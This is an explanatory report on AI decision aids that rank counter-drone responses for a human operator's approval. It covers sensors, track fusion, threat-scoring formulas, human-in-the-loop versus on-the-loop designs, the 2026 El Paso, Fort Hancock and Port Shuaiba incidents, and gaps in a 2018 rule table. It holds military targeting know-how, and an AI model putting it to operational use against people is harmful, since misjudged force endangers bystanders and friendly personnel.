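# AI systems that recommend countermeasures against drones for human approval: how they work and where they can fail

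## What a countermeasure recommender does

A countermeasure recommender is software that helps a person decide how to respond to a drone. It is part of a counter-drone system, the set of sensors, screens and devices that guards a place such as an air base, airport or power station. When the sensors detect a drone, the recommender compares the responses available at that moment and shows the operator one or a ranked few to approve, change or reject. A countermeasure is any response, including watching the drone or warning people on the ground. An effector is a device that acts on the drone itself, such as a jammer, net or missile. Military writers call drones unmanned aircraft systems, which is why much of the literature uses the abbreviation C-UAS.

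In a notional case, a radar at an air base picks up a small object three kilometres out, flying towards the fence at 15 metres a second, which leaves 200 seconds before it arrives. The software opens a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course, and turns a camera towards it. A minute later the camera shows four rotors and something slung underneath. The base expects no friendly flights, so the software marks the track as probably hostile and ranks three responses. An interceptor drone carrying a net is first. Jamming the drone's radio link is second, with a note that this would also disrupt the base's own radios. The gun is last because its line of fire crosses a public road. The operator can accept the first option, pick another or refuse all three. The drone is now a little over two minutes away, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach it.

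### From detection to assessment

Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (2025), divide this work into the stages of detection, identification, decision and defeat. Sensors first detect an object in the air. Identification then establishes whether it is friend or foe, either electronically or by comparing its place, timing and flight plan with what the defenders expect. In the decision stage, the operator first decides whether to engage, given the tactical situation, the political climate and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that set what force may be used, when and against what. The operator then chooses the means based on the drone's direction, altitude, distance and speed. In the defeat stage, the operator uses the chosen effector and checks by eye or by sensor whether it worked.

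If the countermeasure does not work, the operator tries another, and the chain repeats until the drone is down or has reached its target. If the net misses in the case above, the drone is now several hundred metres closer, the interceptor is out of position, and the recommender has to rank a shorter list in less time.

The recommender covers all or most of the decision stage. It takes tracks that have already been identified, scores how dangerous each one is (threat evaluation) and matches effectors to them (pairing). Its role ends when the operator responds. Errors from earlier stages affect its recommendations, so if the camera software has mistaken a delivery drone for an armed one, the top recommendation will be suited to an armed drone.

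A list that contains only weapons also leaves out the first of the operator's two choices, because it assumes that somebody ought to engage. Jacco Dominicus of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre chaired a NATO research group, and his 2021 paper on its findings, *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems*, lists fourteen questions that bear on a decision to intervene. A system can answer a few of them from its own data, such as how many objects are in the air and which effectors are ready. Others call for judgement, such as what the drone's pilot wants, what will probably happen if nobody intervenes, and how the adversary will react. A recommender either leaves those to the operator or answers them with assumptions that somebody made beforehand.

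The same group listed fifteen effects a defender might want, from "ignore" and "monitor" to "destroy". Those in between include distracting the pilot, delaying the drone, capturing it and making its explosives harmless. A drone rushing at a compound with a bomb calls for an effect near the "destroy" end of the list. A drone circling with a camera may not, because it is cheap, its owner will probably launch another, and the defenders may learn more by following it home to find out who flies it and what interests them. A recommender that cannot propose "keep watching" will give its operator bad advice in this fairly ordinary situation, however well it ranks the weapons.

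### The effectors

Radio jamming overpowers the signal between the drone and its pilot, so it works only on drones that depend on that link. Depending on its settings, a jammed drone may land or fly back to where it started. A jammer that covers a wide band of frequencies will also disrupt many other radio signals nearby.

Satellite-navigation jamming blocks signals from GPS and its equivalents. A drone that steers by them may hover, land or use its inertial sensors to head for a preset point, but every other receiver in the area loses the signal too. Spoofing sends a false signal that makes the drone's navigation system compute the wrong position, so the defenders can lead the drone away or bring it down. Spoofing takes more skill than jamming and also affects every receiver nearby. Its collateral effect, or unintended harm, is arguably worse, because a jammed receiver usually shows a fault,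 while a spoofed one may simply show the wrong position.

Control takeover breaks into a drone's radio link and lets the defenders fly it. It works only if the drone is using a radio link and the equipment recognises the signal. It disturbs little else, but the defenders then have to land the drone, possibly without knowing what it is carrying.

Nets tangle a drone's rotors. They have a short range and work poorly in strong wind or against a drone that manoeuvres, but they scatter little debris and can bring the drone down intact for investigators, though whatever it carries may come down with it.

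Interceptor drones, which Dominicus calls hunter-killer drones, fly up to the target and ram it, net it, shoot at it, or jam it from close by at a power low enough not to affect other equipment. They must reach the target in time. On the way, they give the operator a closer look at it, which no other effector does, and they can trail a drone back to its pilot. A collision drops the wreckage of both drones.

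Guns range from rifles to radar-aimed cannon whose shells burst into pellets near the target. Dominicus rates the chance of a hit with hand-aimed small arms as very low. At longer ranges a cannon shell takes several seconds to arrive, and a manoeuvring drone can move out of its path in that time. Missed rounds, pellets and wreckage fall on whatever is below.

Missiles reach further, but most were built for aircraft and do not always work against small drones. They are also expensive. In 2017 someone shot down a quadcopter with a Patriot, a missile designed for use against aircraft and other missiles. Debris from the missile also adds to debris from the drone.

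Lasers can dazzle a drone's camera at low power, damage its optics at higher power, and burn through its structure or electronics at the highest power. They need clear air and must stay on the target long enough to work. Any light that misses the drone keeps going and may reach an aircraft.

Microwave emitters send out a strong pulse that disrupts or destroys electronics. The beam spreads, which limits its range but lets one pulse hit several drones at once. It also hits any other electronics in its path, and a drone with disabled circuits falls wherever it is.

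The NATO group's list also includes water jets, ultrasound and trained eagles. Handlers used the eagles in service but gave them up because they took too much training and manpower.

### Why operators want help choosing

In the air-base case, changing one fact changes the list of recommended countermeasures. Thick cloud rules out a laser. If the drone flies a preset route without a radio link, there is no link to jam or use to take control. A gust may rule out the net. Over a crowded town, the gun and the missile become hard to justify, and the choice may become whether to let the drone pass over the houses before acting. *Warrior Partners with SAE Media's C-UAS Hub* (Osborn, 2025) also describes how the choice depends on cloud, the risk of fragments over populated areas, and swarms, which might call for an explosive burst over a wide area. Dominicus's group concluded that there was no single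 solution to small drones and that none was coming in the foreseeable future.

For years the choice of countermeasure mattered less because few operators had more than one. Dominicus cites a catalogue of 537 counter-drone products, updated at the end of 2019, in which more than three quarters of the systems that could intervene did so by jamming or spoofing. Most systems then in use had a single way of acting on a drone, so the operator only had to decide whether to switch it on. More options have become available since. ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross* reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force picked four laser and microwave systems for a pilot programme. The task force has also bought computerised sights that help soldiers hit drones with rifles.

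As effectors have multiplied, so have the screens that operators must watch. In the radar-and-camera systems that Dominicus describes, one person watches the radar and hands each contact to a second person at the camera. The two of them or a higher headquarters decide what to do, and often yet another person fires. This arrangement is tolerable for a few days, as at a G20 summit, but unworkable for guarding an air base all year. Colonel John Peterson, director of the US Army's Counter UAS University at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, complained to Osborn in September 2025 of "swivel chair operations", in which operators turn from one system to another. He wanted a "decision aid" that would identify threats quickly, work out how to engage them and match sensors to shooters, giving the commander or operator time to decide.

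Buyers can satisfy one part of that request without the other. Putting every sensor and effector on one screen saves operators from turning between separate displays, but it doesn't give them advice. In 2021 Dominicus found that most systems offered their operators a two-dimensional map, sometimes with a sound to announce a new contact. Dominicus's description of a true decision aid is a fair specification of a recommender. Such an aid would keep a ranked list of threats up to date and advise which effector to use on which target, taking into account the effect the defenders want, the risk of collateral damage and the rules of engagement.

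### In the loop and on the loop

In the air-base case, nothing launches until the operator approves it, an arrangement called a human in the loop. With one setting changed, the same software, with the same ranking, has a human on the loop, meaning the interceptor launches when a countdown ends unless the operator stops it. If the operator is confused or busy with another track and doesn't respond, the interceptor stays on the ground under the first arrangement and launches under the second.

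Dominicus wanted the next generation of systems to move from the first to the second, and would consider full automation where the effector carries little risk or where the threat is high. The low-risk condition is easy to accept, at least for a net over an empty airfield. The high-threat condition is harder to accept. Serious threats tend to call for guns and missiles, so it would remove human approval in the cases where a mistaken shot does the most damage. It is also in tension with Dominicus's statements that defenders must set and follow rules of engagement where an effector could harm people or disrupt civilian life, and that human judgement belongs in any decision to use potentially lethal force.

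The main argument for automation is speed, since an operator who must work through every track by hand can be too slow to stop a large group of drones. Grigoraș and Mușat would have people identify targets and let the system choose and run the interception, which they describe as "completely free of human error". That claim is too strong because people write the rankings and set the limits, and if a tired operator confirms a wrong identification under this scheme, nobody checks it again before the shot. Opponents argue that a person should approve each use of force, a view that has long been debated in law.

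### What is in use

The clearest public description of a working recommender concerns Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2), Northrop Grumman software that US forces use widely. In October 2024 the company announced an addition to it, the Advanced Battle Manager. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the tool takes the sensor data FAAD C2 already receives, analyses the threat and recommends the best available weapon for each target, while avoiding shots at friendly aircraft. According to the company's text, which COTS Journal carried in *A.I. enhancement creates faster decision-making with a single click*, the user responds with one button on a tablet. Much as in the air-base case, the software pairs weapons with targets and a person then acts. This account comes from the manufacturer, as does the statement that the Army would deploy the tool shortly. In 2025 Grigoraș and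 Mușat still placed FAAD C2 among the systems that rely on manual work.

Much more money has gone into the shared screen. The Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in 2025 to coordinate counter-drone work across the US government, and in March 2026 the task force chose Lattice, command software from Anduril, as its common platform. Scher (2026), who announced the choice for the task force in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, describes shared data, coordinated responses and a common view of the airspace, but does not mention a function that recommends an effector. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* also describes Lattice as a user interface that links sensors and effectors.

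Bolder descriptions of Lattice come from its manufacturer, Anduril. When the Army picked Lattice for a separate fire-control programme in November 2025, Stars and Stripes (2025) described software that uses AI "to prioritize and destroy drone swarms", attributing the description to the manufacturer. In ASDNews' *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (2025), Anduril warns of swarms "striking before human decision loops close". This is an argument for buying fast software, but it doesn't specify what an operator would see or approve. Lattice may well rank effectors, but the buyer's public account establishes only that it connects them.

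At least twenty vendors took part in a US Northern Command exercise in Arizona in September 2026 and had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice, according to Vincent (2026) in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*. Robert Fletcher, who leads the sensor branch at the test site, told Vincent that the aim was "plug-and-play" equipment that users can buy and move around freely.

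Denmark signed two contracts in 2026. Its procurement agency announced the first, with the radar maker Terma, on 19 August. Nordic Defence Sector, drawing on the agency's release and on Terma, describes a system that links sensors across the country and uses AI to classify and prioritise what they detect. The second contract, with the software company Systematic, followed on 8 October. The Danish outlet Krigeren reports that AI will analyse and combine the data, flag patterns, anomalies and possible threats, and contribute to a picture that the armed forces can share with the police.

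The Czech site Centrum.cz adds in *Skoro dvě stě hlášení o dronech za dva týdny* that Systematic's software will also recommend a response to the operator, with a person still deciding. Krigeren describes no such function, so the claim needs better support. Centrum.cz also points out that Systematic's English press release called the contract the first known of its kind in NATO, while the Danish one said "among the first". The need for the software is better established. According to Centrum.cz, hundreds of drone reports in autumn 2025 ended up in spreadsheets and e-mails, outside the common operational picture, and the new software should clear that overload.

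## From sensor data to a list of threats

A recommender can only rank responses to objects on its list, which other parts of the counter-drone system build from sensor reports. In the air-base case, this took about a minute from the first radar contact to a track marked as probably hostile. In that minute, the software had to work out whether anything was there, which reports concerned the same object, what the object was and whose it was, and estimate how soon it could do harm. The operator may have no way to spot a mistake at any of these steps.

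### What each sensor can detect

Radar sends out radio pulses and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and height. It works in the dark and can detect a drone that sends out no signals. But a small drone returns a weak echo, and Dominicus points out that birds return similar echoes and fly in similar ways at similar speeds. More sophisticated radars can tell the two apart by detecting propellers, counting the blades and measuring how fast they spin.

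Radio sensors pick up the link between a drone and its pilot. If several aerials are some distance apart, the signal reaches each at a slightly different time, and the system can use the differences to locate the drone or the pilot. If the signal matches an entry in the system's library, the operator also learns the drone's model. Other radio traffic in cities makes all this harder, and radio sensors can't detect a drone that flies without a link.

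Cameras, ordinary or infrared, give an accurate direction and an image from which a person or a program can identify the object. A camera usually needs something else to aim it, because a lens that magnifies a distant speck covers only a small patch of sky. A single camera also needs a laser range finder to measure distance, and fog or low cloud can block its view. Microphones can pick up a drone's rotors, but usually only within a few hundred metres, and wind or traffic noise shortens that range. Lidar, which scans with laser pulses, measures distance and shape well but also depends on the weather.

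Dominicus's group concluded that no single sensor would meet every need and favoured combining several, which is called sensor fusion. One design in the paper starts with a radar set to be very sensitive, so that it misses few drones but produces more false contacts. A camera or lidar then checks each contact, with image-recognition software doing as much of the checking as possible to save manpower. Another design mounts the sensors on a drone, which extends their range and can fly up to a contact for a closer look.

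### Combining reports into one track

Fusion software first has to decide which sensor reports describe the same object. Suppose the radar places an object 40 metres left of the road that leads to the gate, with a typical error of 20 metres. At the same moment, the camera's line of sight passes 25 metres left of the road, with a typical error of 5 metres. If both sensors detected the same object, the typical gap between their reports would be the square root of 20² + 5², or about 21 metres. The actual gap is 15 metres, so the software treats the reports as one object. If the gap were 80 metres, it would open a second track.

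It then averages the two positions, weighting each by one divided by the square of its error. The camera's error is a quarter of the radar's, so its report counts 16 times as much. The combined estimate is about 26 metres to the left of the road, with an error of just under 5 metres, slightly smaller than the camera's alone.

This works well when the match is right. If the software mistakenly matches a bird that crossed in front of the camera to a drone, it averages their positions and still reports a smaller error, because the formula assumes the match is correct. The operator sees a single track that looks steady and precise. Worse, if the image software then correctly classifies the bird, the drone's track is labeled "bird" and may drop off the list.

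The system estimates a drone's speed and course from changes in its position, and the early estimates are poor. With a position error of 20 metres, two radar reports taken a second apart could easily give a speed that is wrong by 28 metres a second, nearly twice the drone's actual speed. If the reports are ten seconds apart, the error is about 3 metres a second. Many radars also measure motion towards them directly, from the change in the echo's frequency, but this gives only part of the drone's velocity. A system that scores tracks as soon as they appear will therefore sometimes put a new one at the top of the list and move it back down a few seconds later.

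Tracks also get lost, for example when a drone flies behind a hill. The software can keep estimating the drone's position for a while by assuming that it kept its course, but the possible error grows quickly. After a minute, a drone flying at 15 metres a second could be anywhere within 900 metres of its last known position. The software eventually deletes the track, after a delay that somebody has to choose. If the delay is too long, the screen fills with objects that left long ago, and if it is too short, a dangerous drone disappears from the list while it is still flying.

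Israeli forces lost contact with a drone in this way in October 2024. According to the preliminary military findings in Ynetnews' *Chased by fighter jets, Hezbollah drone disappears before fatal explosion*, radar detected two drones launched by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Israeli forces intercepted one, and jets and helicopters pursued the other until it vanished from radar. No siren sounded before it exploded minutes later at an army base near Binyamina, killing four soldiers. A recommender could partly guard against this by keeping a lost track on the list, marked as lost, with the area the drone could have reached since then.

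### What it is and whose it is

Classification means sorting an object into a type, such as bird, balloon, quadcopter or fixed-wing drone. Even good classification software raises many false alarms when drones are rare. Suppose the sensitive radar in Dominicus's first design reports 200 contacts in one day, of which 2 are drones and the rest are birds, balloons and clutter. The image software labels 95 per cent of objects correctly. It will probably recognise both drones, but also label about 10 of the other 198 objects as drones. About five in six of its drone alerts would then be false, even though a developer could truthfully call the software 95 per cent accurate.

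Checking an object again with the same camera helps less than checking it with a different kind of sensor, because something that resembles a drone in one image will probably resemble one in the next. At a distance, a balloon may look like a drone on camera, but it has no propellers for a radar to detect.

The software can also fail to recognise a drone because it was never given an example of that type. Dominicus mentions the January 2018 attack on the Russian air base at Khmeimim in Syria, in which the attackers allegedly used 13 home-made aircraft built from plywood and insulating foam. The software should list an object that matches nothing in its library as "unknown". If it has to choose the nearest match from a fixed set of types, the operator gets a confident answer based on little evidence.

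Identification then classifies the object as friendly, neutral or hostile. Under a hypothetical set of rules, a track is friendly if it returns a valid coded reply or matches a flight on the day's list, neutral if it broadcasts a civilian registration and stays out of the restricted area, and hostile if it carries a visible weapon towards the site. Everything else remains unknown. Many tracks will fall into this last group, including drones flown by hobbyists who forgot to register and by scouts filming the fence. Dominicus notes that registration, transponders and no-fly zones make drones that break the rules stand out. This helps an air base at home more than a unit abroad, where insurgents have no reason to register their drones.

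Intent is even harder to determine, and Dominicus treats it as a separate requirement. No sensor measures intent, so the system has to infer it from what the drone carries, where it is heading and how it behaves. The same behaviour often fits several purposes. A drone that circles a fuel depot could belong to a spy, an attacker choosing a target or a company that inspects tanks.

### Scoring the threat

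Threat evaluation uses these estimates to rank the drones by priority. A simple version uses the time each drone would take to reach the site. The software first calculates the closing speed, which is how fast the drone's distance to the site is shrinking. This equals the drone's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its course and the straight line to the site. For example, a drone flying 60 degrees off that line closes at half its speed. The software then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to arrive.

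A notional priority score could then be:

score = chance that the object is hostile × (1 − time to arrive ÷ 300 seconds)

An object scores zero if it is more than 300 seconds away or not approaching. Suppose the quadcopter is 140 seconds from the fence and three more objects have appeared around the air base.

| Object | Distance | Speed and course | Time to arrive | Chance hostile | Score | Score if the label is "hostile" |
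|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2,100 m | 15 m/s, straight in | 140 s | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Fixed-wing drone | 3,400 m | 20 m/s, straight in | 170 s | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Passing drone | 2,000 m | 25 m/s, 60° off | 160 s | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Hovering drone | 600 m | not moving | none | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed-wing drone ranks first by this score because it is almost certainly hostile and not far behind the quadcopter. The scores for the passing and hovering drones are poor. If the passing drone keeps its course, it will never come closer than about 1.7 kilometres, yet the formula treats it as due to arrive in 160 seconds. The hovering drone scores zero because it isn't moving, even though it is the nearest of the four and very probably hostile. It could be filming the base, or it could start moving within seconds.

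Both faults are easy to fix. The designer can add a factor for how near each drone will pass, and a minimum score for anything hostile within a kilometre. But each fix adds a number that somebody has to choose, and such choices can change the ranking. Shortening the 300 seconds to 180, for example, would alone move the quadcopter ahead of the fixed-wing drone. A shorter window gives more weight to how soon an object will arrive and less to the evidence that it is hostile. No window is correct for every site, so the people who run a site should know which one their system uses.

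### What a label leaves out

The quadcopter's 0.56 comes from two earlier estimates. The image software puts the chance that the object is a drone at 0.8. If it is a drone, the estimated chance that it is hostile is 0.7, because no friendly flight is listed, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The remaining 0.44 consists of a 0.2 chance that the object isn't a drone and a 0.24 chance that it is a harmless drone.

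Many systems would pass on less information than this. If the identification software attaches the label "hostile" to any object whose probability of being hostile is above one half and sends only the label, the scoring software has to treat all four objects as certainly hostile. As the last column of the table shows, the quadcopter is then first, the passing drone is second, and the fixed-wing drone, the clearest threat of the four, has fallen to third. If the base has one interceptor ready, the recommender will propose sending it after the quadcopter, the object with the weakest evidence against it.

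Sending the number along with the label prevents this, but a single number doesn't show the source of the doubt. The two parts of the quadcopter's 0.44 call for different checks. If the doubt is about whether the object is a drone, the operator needs a better image, and if it is about whose drone it is, the operator needs to phone whoever else might be flying nearby. A recommender that shows only "56 per cent hostile" doesn't show which check to try first, and there is probably time for only one.

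The numbers also have to be right. Image software often produces a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but isn't one. Testers can check by collecting many objects that the software scored at about 0.8 and counting how many were drones. If only half were, the quadcopter's 0.56 should have been 0.35.

### The balloon near El Paso

Three incidents in early 2026 involved the kinds of mistakes described so far. Public reports do not show that a recommender was used in any of them, so the incidents are evidence about the inputs such software depends on.

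In the second week of February, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers fired a laser at an object in the sky near El Paso, Texas, with the Pentagon's authorisation. An official quoted in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) said that the officers believed they were shooting at a Mexican cartel's drone, but that the object now appeared to have been a shiny mylar party balloon.

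Accounts differ on whether the laser hit anything and, if so, what. Several sources in CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down* said that it brought down one balloon, while one official said that it had also disabled at least one cartel drone. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say*, states that the laser hit nothing. The Trump administration spoke publicly only of cartel drones, but most of the unnamed officials who described the object said it was a balloon.

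The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls US civilian airspace, closed the airspace over El Paso late on 10 February and reopened it hours later. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three government watchdogs to investigate. According to Duckworth (2026), the FAA said that the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment. The two agencies later agreed to conduct joint anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico (Ding, 2026).

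It is unclear from these accounts which sensors the officers used and why they took the object for a drone. Drones are common there. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 within 1,600 feet of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. "Drone" is therefore a reasonable first guess about a small object in the air, and people have less reason to check it. In Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after suspecting drone*, an official said the first assessment was a "possible" foreign drone, a qualification that is lost when software passes on only a label.

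A recommender that received the label "hostile drone" could have made the mistake worse. Jamming has no effect on a balloon, which has no radio link. Software that treated the label as certain would conclude that the drone was flying without a link, drop jamming and recommend something more forceful, such as a laser. Software that kept a 30 per cent chance of "not a drone" could treat the failed jamming as evidence for a balloon. It could also compare the track with the wind, because a balloon drifts with the wind, which a drone usually doesn't do. Leaving a balloon alone does no harm, so while a balloon is still a realistic possibility, the software should rank another look with the camera near the top of its list.

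### The friendly drone at Fort Hancock

Later that month the US military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, a border town about 50 miles from El Paso. A Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, said CBP had not told the Defense Department it was flying there, according to the Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*. The joint statement from the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP described a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace and did not say which agency was at fault.

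Reports also differ on the date. The Los Angeles Times dated the shot to Thursday 26 February, while CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* and Shepardson (2026), in *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*, gave Wednesday 25 February. Wednesday seems more likely, since the news came out on Thursday and its date may have been mistaken for the date of the shot.

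Unlike the officers near El Paso, the soldiers at Fort Hancock were right that they were looking at a drone, but they apparently didn't know whose it was. Radar could not have shown them this. A better camera image might have helped if it showed markings, but a border agency's drone can look much like anybody else's.

The harm from missing flight notices depends on what share of the drones are friendly. Suppose that of 100 drones near a site, 90 are friendly and 10 are hostile, and that friendly pilots report four flights in five. The list then covers 72 of the friendly drones and misses 18, while none of the hostile drones appears on it. A rule that treats every unlisted drone as hostile would be wrong for 18 of the 28 unlisted drones, or nearly two in three. With 10 friendly drones and 90 hostile ones, the same rule would be wrong for about 2% of unlisted drones. Nobody has published figures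 that would place Fort Hancock between these two cases, though the many cartel flights along that border make the soldiers' suspicion easier to understand.

"No matching flight" means little unless the software also has information on how complete its flight list is. It could show the operator which agencies share their flights with the system and when each last sent an update. If an agency known to fly in the area has sent nothing since the day before, the first recommendation should be to call that agency. Friendly fire has also brought down crewed aircraft, in 2003 and again in 2026 (F-15E fighters), even though they are far easier to keep track of than small drones.

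### No track at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone struck a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Families and reporters saw a heavily redacted version of the Army's inquiry at the start of December. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* quotes the inquiry's central finding that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone, and that no alarm sounded before it hit. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) reports that an official told the Associated Press the drone was a jet-powered Shahed, a type of Iranian attack drone.

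The soldiers had been in their bunkers since an alarm at 7 a.m. At about 9.38 the loudspeakers announced an all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Some soldiers told investigators they heard an unusual sound for about ten seconds before the explosion, so the drone was probably first detected by ear. Ten seconds is far too short for the steps in this section, which took a minute in the air-base case under easy conditions.

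The reason nothing detected the drone is not public. The Army stated that all its installations in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. A soldier told investigators that the port had no air defence he knew of, and another said the regional command had told them that counter-drone equipment there "was not a priority", as ABC News reported. The Army's and the soldiers' accounts could both be true if the defences covered the country in general but the port only thinly. The reason matters because a radar that missed the drone requires a different fix from a site that had no suitable radar.

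In either case, the recommender had nothing to rank, and better scoring or a better choice of effectors would not have changed that. Software in this position shows the same empty list as when there are no threats.

An empty threat list is good evidence that no drone is approaching only if the sensors would probably have detected one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a drone is approaching, and the sensors would detect nine drones in ten. If they report nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and leaving the bunker looks reasonable. If the sensors do not cover the direction the drone is coming from, the chance is still 10 per cent. A recommender could show the operator which parts of the sky its sensors currently cover, how low they can detect a small object there, and which of them are switched off or out of order. Where coverage is missing, it could still propose staying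 under cover, even with no tracks on the screen.

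## Choosing a countermeasure by fixed rules

The simplest recommenders choose a response to each listed drone using if-then rules that a designer wrote in advance, such as "if the drone is slow and close, recommend the net". The fullest public example is *Counter Unmanned Aerial System Decision-Aid Logic Process (C-UAS DALP)* (Bullard, Ferrell and colleagues, 2018), written by six master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Its rules use combined sensor data to recommend a weapon, which one operator approves or refuses. Navy officials had told the students that sensors and weapons were plentiful, but that operators needed help with the decisions in between, where they became distracted or overwhelmed when many contacts appeared.

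The design is notional and was never fielded. The students had nine months, used no classified data and built neither the software nor a screen for it. They also marked the thresholds in their rules as still to be settled, so it would be unfair to judge the design as a product. But they printed the rules in full, so anyone can work out what advice an operator would get. Public accounts of fielded products contain nothing as detailed.

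### What the rules contain

The rules fall into four groups, which cover whether to engage, which weapon to use, whether that weapon is working and whether using it would endanger anything else.

A track must meet all four conditions of the engagement rule. It must not return the coded reply that allied military aircraft give. It must be man-made, which the software infers from a radio signal or sound that matches the track, or from a usable radar image. It must be unmanned, judging by its size or sound. It must also have crossed a cylindrical boundary over the base that represents the rules of engagement.

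The pairing rules choose the weapon. They apply only to a track that is getting closer, that has returned no coded reply and that the operator has not identified as neutral. There are three of them:

| Weapon | Speed and course | Range | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Closing faster than 100 mph, or course unsteady | Half a mile or more | |
| Net | Closing slower than 100 mph, or course steady | Under half a mile | |
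| Jammer | Closing slower than 100 mph, and course unsteady | Under half a mile | Radio signal detected |

A hundred miles an hour is about 45 metres a second, and half a mile is about 800 metres. A course is steady if it varies by less than 5 degrees either way.

Each weapon must also pass a health check, which it fails if it is switched off, fails its self-test or has no shots left. A jammer doesn't fire shots, so if a programmer entered its shot count as zero, the software would never recommend it.

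The collateral check fails if a missed shot or debris from the drone could land on ground that is not clear, or if a friendly object is within 500 yards or a neutral one within 1,000 yards. Whoever installs the system sets which ground counts as clear, based on how people use the land around the base, so the check doesn't account for temporary changes such as a bus stopping there.

The operator does the rest, including identifying the drone by eye, deciding whether it is neutral, checking who is on the ground at that moment, confirming that the rules of engagement permit a shot, and authorising it. Bullard and colleagues wanted to make the human decision as simple as an authorisation, but several of these tasks are harder than the ones they gave to the software. The rules treat a drone as not neutral until the operator identifies it as neutral, and they do not include a check against a flight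 list. The border agency's drone that soldiers shot down near Fort Hancock would have met the first three engagement conditions unless it carried a military transponder.

### Trying every combination

The pairing rules depend mainly on speed, course and range. Each has two possible values, which makes eight combinations. If the weapons are working and the collateral check has passed, the rules give these results:

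| Closing speed | Course | Range | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 mph | Steady | Half a mile or more | Missile |
| Over 100 mph | Unsteady | Half a mile or more | Missile |
| Under 100 mph | Unsteady | Half a mile or more | Missile |
| Under 100 mph | Steady | Half a mile or more | None |
| Over 100 mph | Steady | Under half a mile | Net |
| Under 100 mph | Steady | Under half a mile | Net |
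| Under 100 mph | Unsteady | Under half a mile | Net, and also jammer if there is a radio signal |
| Over 100 mph | Unsteady | Under half a mile | None |

The rules leave two cases without a weapon. At long range, only the missile has a rule, and it covers drones that are fast or unsteady, so a slow, steady drone gets no weapon. At short range, the net rule covers drones that are slow or steady and the jammer rule covers only slow ones, so a fast, unsteady drone gets no weapon.

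The long-range gap is more serious because a slow drone flying straight in is the usual case. Bullard and colleagues collected the specifications of eleven small drones, all with top speeds below 100 mph and ten below 50 mph. The quadcopter in the air-base case flies a steady course at about 34 mph. With 140 seconds left, the system has no weapon to recommend under these rules. It recommends the net 86 seconds later, when the quadcopter crosses the half-mile line with 54 seconds left.

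The engagement rule may recommend an attack before the software has paired a weapon with the drone. Bullard and colleagues mention a base whose orders forbid using any weapon until the drone is within one nautical mile, or about 1,850 metres. If the engagement boundary were set there, the software would recommend the paired weapon for 70 seconds before it had paired one. The rules don't specify what the operator would see during that time, and an operator might well take a blank as advice to wait.

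The same students had described two weapons that might have filled the gap. They chose lasers as one of their four types of countermeasure and noted lasers' long range, but wrote no rule for them. They also described jamming as useful from short to long range where guns and missiles are forbidden, but their jammer rule stops at half a mile.

The jammer and net rules also overlap. Every drone that satisfies the jammer rule is slow and close, so it satisfies the net rule too. The system can therefore recommend the jammer alone only when the net launcher is empty or broken, which is probably not what the students intended. They gave no rule for choosing between the two. Their requirements ask for the best countermeasure and also for the ability to list recommendations for all of them, so an operator might see one countermeasure or two.

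People who write rules for businesses have met both problems. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) studies a standard format for tables of rules, such as a bank might use to decide on a loan. Whoever writes a table in that format declares what happens when several rules match. They can forbid it, allow it only if the rules agree, give each rule a priority, take the first match in the list, or collect all the matches. If the 2018 table used the first match, it would always select the net over the jammer when both matched. Collecting both suits a human in the loop better, provided somebody also decides which to show first. Another solution is to write mutually exclusive rules, so that no two can match at once. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) includes a set of such rules for keeping friendly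 drones apart by slowing down, holding speed or speeding up, which the software goes through in a fixed order.

The business standard, from the standards body OMG, also covers cases where no rule in a table matches. The table then returns a default answer if its author supplied one, and otherwise an empty value. A counter-drone table could use "no weapon rule covers this drone, keep the camera on it" as its default, so the operator would at least know that no weapon rule matched.

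Calvanese and colleagues also showed how a program can find these faults. It treats each rule as a box in a space with one axis for each input (here, closing speed, variation in course, and range). Two rules apply wherever boxes overlap, and a rule is missing wherever there is no box. They tested the method on large tables derived from credit-lending data. Because the method uses the actual numbers, it also finds cases that don't show up in an eight-row table. For example, a drone closing at exactly 100 mph is neither fast nor slow under the 2018 rules, so they assign no weapon to a steady one at long range. This would hardly ever happen if the software measured speed to two decimal places, but it could happen often if it rounded to the nearest ten.

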